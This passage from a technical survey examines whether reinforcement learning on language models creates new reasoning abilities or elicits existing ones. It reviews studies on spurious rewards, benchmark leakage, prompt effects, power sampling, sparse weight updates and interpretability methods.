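3. Sample the base model and measure how reliably it performs each kind of step. Set aside the problems it never solves by sound reasoning, then sample those again, so that a few unlucky failures don't count as missing abilities.
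4. Train one copy with reinforcement learning and another with RFT on the base model's own correct answers. Li and Liu argue that this is a fairer comparison for reward than ordinary SFT.
5. Test all the models with fresh samples, and count the problems that each one gained and lost. Follow Yang in using confidence bands that cover the whole curve.

If the base model matches the trained model within the agreed budget, using sound solutions, training elicited the ability. If the trained model regularly solves problems that the base model still fails to solve, training created an ability within that budget. The single-step measurements would then help show whether the model became more reliable at steps it could already do or found a different method.

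The two sides would still have to agree on how many attempts to allow. They could set two budgets, such as 128 attempts to reflect what a user might pay for and 4,096 to reflect what a determined researcher might try. Even 4,096 failures would not prove that an ability is missing, so the verdict would apply only to the stated budget. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, sensibly advises researchers not to switch between pass@1 and pass@k to make a result look better.

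Such a test is practical for small models. Giving a model 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems means generating about 12.3 million answers. Yang reduced this to about 3.6 million per model by first drawing 256 answers to every problem, then 4,096 more for only the 700 hardest.

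## Whether the reward itself produces the gain

A model can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons other than being rewarded for correct answers. A GRPO run also gets the model used to the prompt and answer format, makes its answers more predictable, and changes which methods it uses most. To separate these effects, researchers have removed the correctness signal, or skipped training, and measured how much of the gain remains.

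### Random, wrong and format-only rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
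| One example | Matching the known answer to a single training question | 26.0 |
| Wrong answer | Matching the untrained model's most common answer, on questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Rewards for wrong answers may have carried some information, because many of those answers were close to the right ones and came from largely sound reasoning.

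The correctness of the reward mattered more on newer questions. On AIME 2024, the correct reward added 15.3 points and the random reward added 10.2. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The results also depended on the model family. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards, and the OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct answers. The comparison with random and wrong rewards therefore suggests that the correctness of the reward accounted for most of the gain in OLMo2 and much less of it in Qwen2.5-Math.

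### Python that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that might explain Qwen2.5-Math's gains. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% or 35.0% for answers without code (the paper gives both figures).

With most of the rewards, including the reward for wrong answers, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

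A correlation like this doesn't prove that code caused the gain, so Shao and colleagues also got the models to write code without any training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The two models that got worse either didn't write code on their own or did worse when they did.

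They then withheld the reward from any answer containing Python. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if code was the cause. The wrong-answer reward still helped as much as before on MATH500, though less on harder tests, so it must have encouraged something else too, possibly less repetition. The correct-answer reward also still worked. In the original run with that reward, the model used more code at first, then less as it became more accurate in ordinary language, which suggests it was learning something it didn't learn from the random reward.

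### Why random rewards have any effect

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a random reward on average pushes right answers down as much as it pushes them up. Without clipping, the expected update is zero. Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, that does not explain why random rewards work.

Clipping makes the random pushes lopsided. Suppose a token had probability 0.5 when the model sampled the answer, and the clipping range is 20%. If repeated updates raise that probability above 0.6, clipping removes pushes that would raise it further but keeps those that would lower it. Below 0.4 the reverse happens, so the probability tends to return to between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token that started at 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never takes effect, but the lower limit still tends to bring the probability back up. Tokens that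 were already likely therefore tend to become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, these could include the tokens that begin a Python solution.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. Runs with other random seeds were unstable, and some improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping in the February 2026 revision.

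Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and argue that it is not a meaningful learning signal in itself. In their account, clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, which can accompany better scores but doesn't guarantee them. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Oertell and colleagues, whom they cite, found instead that random rewards did not consistently improve performance, and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. Researchers therefore disagree about both how widespread the effect is and what causes it.

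### Leaked test questions

Another possibility is that the model's training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first part of a benchmark question to complete. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the number $2^{24}$, and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

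The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a question from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were new, the figure was 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the older questions, probably with worked solutions, were in its pretraining data.

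Leakage also affects the pass@k evidence. Many of those studies tested Qwen2.5 on MATH500 and AIME 2024, where a base model can get credit for a problem because it has memorized the answer. Failing to reproduce the question doesn't rule out leakage, since a model may have memorized a solution without the question's exact wording.

To test rewards on problems that couldn't have leaked, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of each length and kept 300 for testing. The answers had long decimal expansions, so exact matches were rare and a reward of 0 or 1 made training unstable. For the correct-answer run they used partial credit instead. If the model answers $a$ and the true value is $b$, the reward is

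$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 to a problem whose value is 100 earns about 0.75.

With the correct reward, the model improved steadily, and its average score rose above the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly destroyed performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with the correct reward, but it never passed its best-of-16 score.

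Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage explains the success of random rewards on MATH500. In their account, the model already gave high probability to the memorised solutions, and clipping made them even more likely. The arithmetic results fit this account but don't prove it, because Shao and colleagues' explanation would predict the same failure if writing Python helps with competition problems but not with bare arithmetic. The correct reward also depended on how close the model's answer was to the right one, while the random reward was a coin flip, so the two runs differed in more than whether the reward was correct.

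*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The partial-prompt test is better because it measures memorisation separately from the gain.

### Prompts and weak baselines

Part of the gain may appear only because the prompt format lowered the model's starting score. A chat template surrounds a question with markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Base models haven't been trained on conversations in this format, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template made its base models much worse at MATH500. They estimate that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement came from adapting to the template, because training mostly brought the model up to the score it already got without one.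 They also cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that leaving out dialogue-style prompting can improve mathematical reasoning.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Shao and colleagues describe the prompt as placeholder text, the kind designers use to fill a page. If the 19.4% is in percentage points, this is only two points less than the gain from 300 steps of random rewards.

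A study that measures the base model under one bad prompt will therefore overstate what training added. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several reinforcement learning papers with stronger published results for the same starting models. They acknowledge that giving worked examples only to the untrained model isn't entirely fair, but they argue that training that supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no further training.

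### Training a model to be more confident

Instead of a random reward, a program can use the model's own confidence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer. Entropy minimisation trains the model to lower it, without checking whether any answer is right. Chen, Li and colleagues write that two groups, Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, trained models this way and reported substantial improvements.

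Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Reducing the entropy to zero will normally leave only the first answer. If the first answer is right, accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 100%, but if the second is right, accuracy falls from 40% to 0%. Over many questions, reducing entropy helps when the model's most frequent answers are usually right. The majority-vote reward depends on the same condition.

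In practice, training reduces the entropy of whole written solutions or of their tokens, which is less closely tied to final answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that rewards based on confidence or self-consistency produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but these did not transfer to Llama or OLMo. Chen, Li and colleagues found that minimising entropy alone was not enough to improve performance. The successes show that some models can gain from more consistent answers, but this kind of training cannot correct a confident mistake.

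### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, removed both the reward and the training. They changed only how a program draws answers from the base model. Their target, the power distribution, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

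With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This distribution is the KL-penalised optimum described earlier when the reward is the base model's own log-probability. Setting $r = \log p$ gives $p\,e^{\log p/\beta} = p^{\,1+1/\beta}$, so $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$.

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that lowering the sampling temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, at probability 0.6, or B, at 0.4, and that A has three equally likely endings while B has only one. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks A 84% of the time, since $0.6^4/(0.6^4+0.4^4) \approx 0.84$. But each complete answer beginning with A has a probability of only 0.2, while the one beginning with B has 0.4. Sampling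 from the power distribution with exponent 4 therefore gives B 84% of the time, since $0.4^4/(0.4^4 + 3 \times 0.2^4) \approx 0.84$. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a few very likely answers.

The sum in the denominator covers far too many answers to compute. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids it by comparing only two answers at a time:

1. Draw a stretch of text from the base model.
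2. Pick a random position, discard what follows, and let the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on how likely it is compared with the old one.
4. Repeat, then extend the text and do the same again.

If the program draws new endings of the same length directly from the base model, the probability of keeping one is

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{old})}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right).$$

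The exponent is $\alpha - 1$ because the model already proposes likely endings more often. With $\alpha = 4$, the program always keeps a more likely ending, and it keeps an ending that is half as likely with probability 1/8.

Karan and Du report that a single answer produced this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. The method is slow because the model writes many endings for each answer. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the slowness to picking positions uniformly, since only a few points in an answer involve a real choice. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from another sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster.

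The course notes *What Fundamentally Does Reinforcement Learning Do?* warn that Karan and Du's experiments rely heavily on Qwen2.5-style models. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that a few borrowed tokens recovered most of a trained model's gain, tried Karan and Du's method on Qwen3-4B-Base with $\alpha = 4$. They built each answer in 16 blocks, with 10 rewriting steps per block.

| Problems | Standard sampling (%) | Most probable token each time (%) | Power sampling (%) |
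|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 (90) | 10.0 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 |

Over all 120 problems, power sampling averaged 10.9%, compared with 19.3% for the GRPO-trained version. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text can favour repetition. Sharpening may therefore match reinforcement learning where the base model's most likely solutions are good. On these problems, though, the GRPO run must have added something else, even if only a better choice among the base model's solutions.

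### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses the correctness signal without the gradient. Its method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of a model and adds a different small random change to the weights of each. It scores every copy on 200 labelled training examples and keeps the best 50. On a new question, each of the 50 gives an answer, and RandOpt returns the most common one.

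With models of up to 8 billion weights, RandOpt matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most settings for the same amount of training computation. But it voted over 50 answers per test question, while the usual PPO and GRPO scores were based on one. Voting over 50 answers also improved the PPO and GRPO models, and RandOpt did substantially worse with only its best copy. Still, the advantage did not depend entirely on voting. Fine-tuning a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 50 copies' answers raised its GSM8K score from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% from the vote.

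Some of the improvement was in how the answers were formatted. Gan and Isola sorted the questions on which a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gained credit. On 19.0% of all GSM8K questions, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a form that the strict grading program rejected. On another 12.3%, its answer had been wrong. Format corrections also made up a large share of GRPO's gains.

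RandOpt still needs labels, so it doesn't show that a model can improve without a reward. Its training scores serve as rewards, but the method uses them only to choose among random changes to the weights. Picking 50 altered copies of the model out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits of information, roughly as much as 50 characters of text. Useful changes must therefore be common near the pretrained weights, which supports the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability.

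Helpful random changes to the weights are common only in models that have already learned a lot. RandOpt failed on the smallest GPT-2 and on untrained networks. For Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the share of random changes that left the GSM8K score at least as high as before rose from 0% at half a billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. Gan and Isola suggest that this partly explains why random rewards can improve a model, since a push in an arbitrary direction may help if many directions do. They leave open how far the method can go beyond what the original model could do.

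### Two opening tokens

The smallest intervention so far changes only how an answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". They raised its MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version AI2 trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, beginning with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

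They chose the opening tokens without using any correct answers. A search found 20 openings that the model was already likely to write. For each one, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then picked the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. Like entropy minimisation, this uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness, but it does not change the model's weights. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 they tested.

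Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own GRPO runs, the probability of the opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. When they compared the models token by token, most of the difference was in the first two positions. Supplying the opening before any training helped Olmo about as much as 100 GRPO steps and Qwen about as much as 50. Training with the opening fixed added little.

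The opening made Olmo's answers longer, from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. But other openings produced answers about twice that long, and those answers scored below the untouched model's. The opening also kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

They edited the training data to find out where the effect came from. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, so they repeated a shortened mid-training run with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. The model then scored 37.2% on MATH500 when its answers began with "Chicken", up from 2.4% after the same run on unedited data. "Okay" still worked, probably because the model had linked it with reasoning before mid-training. When they also put "Okay," in front of short questions in the data, the model followed that opening with a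 question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

The same kind of edit worked for instructions. After "duck duck goose" replaced "step by step" in the data, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" scored 17%, and "Think step by step" scored 15%.

For these two models, this is the clearest evidence that GRPO mostly made an existing behaviour more common. However, Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. They studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and say that longer training recipes may add abilities that an opening can't reproduce. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment, the opening alone accounted for only about a third of the gain.

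### Controls needed before crediting the reward

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as diagnostic controls, and the other experiments suggest further checks.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the untrained model its best prompt, with and without a chat template and worked examples, and check for right answers in the wrong format | Training only taught the expected format |
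| Repeat the run with random and format-only rewards, using several seeds | The algorithm amplified a habit from pretraining |
| Reward agreement with the model's own majority answer | The model only became more consistent |
| Supply an opening chosen without labels, and try power sampling | A different way of sampling would have been enough |
| Test on problems written or generated after pretraining | The model recalled leaked answers |
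| Use the same labels for RFT or RandOpt | Labels helped, but policy-gradient training was unnecessary |
| Repeat the main comparisons on another model family | The result depends on one model's pretraining |

Researchers should tune these controls as carefully as the main run and report how many tokens each one uses. Power sampling, for example, can use far more computation per answer than the trained model does. Researchers should also choose prompts and openings using problems that aren't in the test, so that the untrained model doesn't gain from being fitted to it.

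The choice of control can change the conclusion. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on MATH500, training with the correct reward scored 7.7 points higher than training with a random reward, but only 2.0 points higher than training with a majority-vote reward. With 500 questions and a score near 78%, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so one run of each can't show that the correct labels helped. Even a tie on one benchmark wouldn't prove that two rewards had the same effect on the model, since the correct reward eventually led it to use less Python and the random reward led it to use more.

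## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

Two models can reach the same score in different ways, so researchers have also looked inside the networks. Some compare the weights before and after training to measure how much training changed them. Others compare activations, the vectors a network computes as it processes text. These suggest which internal signals a model uses, and researchers can alter a signal to see whether the output changes. Neither method directly shows whether the base model could already solve a problem, because that depends on what the whole network does over a long answer.

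### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same (86.0% in R1-Zero). After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% did.

The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers. Two training runs were then repeated, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One of the resulting models scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original run, so training did not need to change the other weights.

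The reward doesn't seem to be the main reason so few weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues compared methods that differ in whether the training answers resemble what the model would write itself.

| Method | Answers close to the model's own | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Yes | 91.2 |
| RFT, repeated with new answers | Yes | 69.4 |
| Preference tuning, familiar answers | Yes | 81.4 |
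| Preference tuning, unfamiliar answers | No | 7.7 |
| SFT | No | 6.8 |

RFT uses the next-token loss but still leaves most weights unchanged. This agrees with the earlier finding that forgetting depends on whose answers a model trains on. But the comparison is rough because several of these models came from different developers.

### Changes too small to register

Rounding also hides many changes to the weights. Developers usually run and store models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the step.

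A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its rounded value changes. One step of reinforcement learning at a typical learning rate moves it by about 0.000003, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. These small moves add up in a more precise copy of the weights that the training program keeps. Miahi and Belilovsky note that Shenfeld and colleagues saw the sparsity disappear when they trained entirely at higher precision.

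*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Mukherjee and colleagues' test for whether a weight had changed was unreliable because it used the same tolerance for large and small weights. With a test suited to bfloat16, the paper found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. In the two ProRL models, more than 60% of the weights had changed.

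Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation, since the precise copy of the weights accumulates small changes. They argue that the structure of the pretrained network steers updates towards particular weights. Five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed more of the same weights than expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that different reinforcement learning runs did not share update directions the way SFT runs did. These results are compatible, because two runs can move the same weight in opposite directions.

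The number of changed weights is a poor guide even to easily measured effects such as forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting more consistently than the size or sparsity of weight changes did.

### Thirteen trained numbers

A change can also be small in the sense that it takes little information to describe. LoRA, a common method of cheap fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the smallest standard version still trains about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way to train as few as one. They replaced each weight matrix $W$ with

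$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the strongest patterns in $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more capacity because it has to fit every token of an example, including accidental details of wording. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per rollout, but that bit relates directly to success. Their GSM8K run used about 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 trained numbers store 208 bits.

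The gain on GSM8K may be partly due to a low starting score. In another of their experiments, the same model scores 88.2% before this training, a figure taken from other researchers' tests. Training 13 numbers on harder problems raised that to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

The revised version of *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) cites the work of Morris and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly activates abilities already latent in the base model. Morris and colleagues are more cautious and call it "one theory" that the model already has the knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. In their tests, which covered only mathematics, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to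 do equally well. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

These 13 numbers can shift nearly every weight in the matrices they control. In Mukherjee and colleagues' models, most weights did not change, but the changes that did occur could not be reduced to a few simple patterns. The 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero amounts to about 94 billion. Both results are called small updates, the first because a few numbers determine the whole update and the second because only a small share of the weights changed.

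### Tracking features with a sparse autoencoder

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning, because networks represent many things in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to break these vectors into simpler parts. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and must rebuild each vector by adding up only a few of them. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "paragraph break", based on the text where it is most active.

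If researchers train a separate SAE for each stage of training, the lists of features don't match. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training one SAE on activations from all the stages together. They saved 13 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during 600 steps of GRPO, including the starting model. Their main SAE had 12,288 features and used 32 of them to rebuild each activation vector. Because all the versions shared the same features, they could measure how much more or less active each one became.

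Most of the change involved about ten features, and it was larger near the output than in the early layers. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity happened in the first 50 steps, mainly in layout features. This fits the earlier evidence that formatting accounts for some benchmark gains.

Du and colleagues therefore also scored answers without regard to format, a measure they call lenient accuracy. They restarted training from the point where progress had levelled off and ran it for 2,000 more steps. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 questions, which would make the gain about 13 questions, and part of it could be chance.

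They also looked for features involved in arithmetic. One criterion was strong activity in the original model's rare correct answers. Removing the chosen features from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by only 0.008. Removing the arithmetic features barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

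The best attempt at adding the same features to the original model raised accuracy by 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. The features were also active in the original model, but their activity faded over the course of an answer, while in the trained model they stayed active throughout. Du and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic depends on a process the model has to sustain, which a constant push in one direction can't reproduce.

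A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after reinforcement learning when it always chose the most probable token. The original model solved each of them within 64 random samples. This is good evidence that, for these fairly easy problems, reinforcement learning elicited an ability the model already had.

The SAE results are less conclusive about whether reinforcement learning can create a feature. The SAE did not account for about 52% of the variation in the activations, and a new feature could be in the part it missed. The main measurements of change came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Du and colleagues describe an artificial test with known features that could address the question directly, but report no results from it. The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model, so not everything present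 before reinforcement learning can be credited to pretraining.

### Attention heads that take on new roles

Each attention step contains several heads that work in parallel. Park, Jeong and Kang used circuit analysis, which estimates how much each head and connection affects a model's output. They called a head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's. An emergent head is an existing head with a larger role, since training does not add heads.

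Park, Jeong and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO, and mapped the circuits every 100 steps. SFT activated many attention heads, about half of them by step 100, and most stayed active. GRPO activated fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward. They interpret this rise and fall as a search that adds heads and drops those that don't help. The main SFT run used a learning rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run, which may explain part of the difference. In a small Llama model, GRPO behaved more like SFT, activating many heads after step 500.

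To check whether the heads mattered, they switched some of them off. Switching off about ten of the heads that emerged under SFT brought most scores close to zero. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the results were mixed:

| Distilled model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion weights | Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
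| 1.5 billion weights | Heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion weights | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion weights | Emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |

The larger model did better on AIME without its supposed reasoning heads. In the smaller model, mathematics depended far more on heads identified from trivia questions than on the supposed reasoning heads, probably because the model needs the trivia heads for almost everything. So a lower score after switching off a head doesn't show that the head is specialised for reasoning.

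Another doubt is that some of the emergent heads may respond to how an answer opens rather than carry out the reasoning that follows. Park, Jeong and Kang found the heads by comparing answers that began in different styles, such as "To determine" for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. They cite a similar warning about SAEs, that features labelled as reasoning may only track the words that tend to accompany it.

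### Steering a base model

A stronger test is to try to rebuild the trained model's behaviour from parts of the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first used small SAEs to sort the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they then found a steering vector, a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning step when added to its activations.

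They then had both models predict each token. When the predictions matched, they kept the token. When the predictions differed, they used the trained model's activations to determine the category and added the matching vector to the base model, which generated the next token. The table shows results on MATH500.

| Trained model | How it was trained | Base model (%) | Steered base model (%) | Trained model (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
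|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT on R1's answers | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

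Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and about 11% for the four distilled models. In the reinforcement learning group, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Choosing categories at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models tested, and random vectors made the base model worse.

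Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. The first conclusion has good support, but the second is less certain because, as they acknowledge, their method may be worse at finding vectors for distilled models.

The base model had help from the trained model, which guided it throughout each answer, and the researchers had fitted the steering vectors to the trained model's choice of tokens. Knowing when to take each step can also be most of a skill. A child who can multiply single digits and add still has to learn long multiplication, which consists of doing those things in the right order.

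### Why a small change can matter

A new ability does not always require a large change to the network. The small changes found in these studies therefore do not show that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, though some people infer this from them.

Suppose one part of a network computes $f(x) = 2x$ and another computes $g(x) = x + 3$. A single weight $s$ controls what the second part receives, so the output is

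$$g\big((1-s)x + s f(x)\big).$$

With $s = 0$, the first part has no effect and the network computes $x + 3$. With $s = 1$, it computes $2x + 3$, so the output for an input of 5 changes from 8 to 13. Only one weight has changed and neither part is new, but the network now computes a function it did not compute before.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found something similar in real models. Adding a direction from a base model's activations to a version fine-tuned for reasoning made that version backtrack, but adding the same direction to the base model did not. The base model already had the signal that the fine-tuned model used to start backtracking.

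A small change in the network can have a larger effect over a long answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of its later input. Reinforcement learning can also turn steps the model already knew into a different procedure, as when the grammar model learned to compress several rewrites into one. Neither case requires many new features or changes to a large share of the weights.

A large change in the weights is equally poor evidence of a new ability. SFT on unfamiliar answers can alter more than 90% of a model's weights even when it mostly teaches a different style. The ProRL models changed more weights than most, but they had also trained for longer.

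Researchers could use the grammar experiment to test the inference directly, because combined steps emerged reliably in some runs and not in others. They could compare how many weights changed in each group of runs. If the numbers were similar, the size of the change would be weak evidence of whether the model had learned a new procedure. They could then look for the internal connections that the combined steps depend on and check whether the pretrained model ever used them together.

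## Whether more reinforcement learning compute changes the answer

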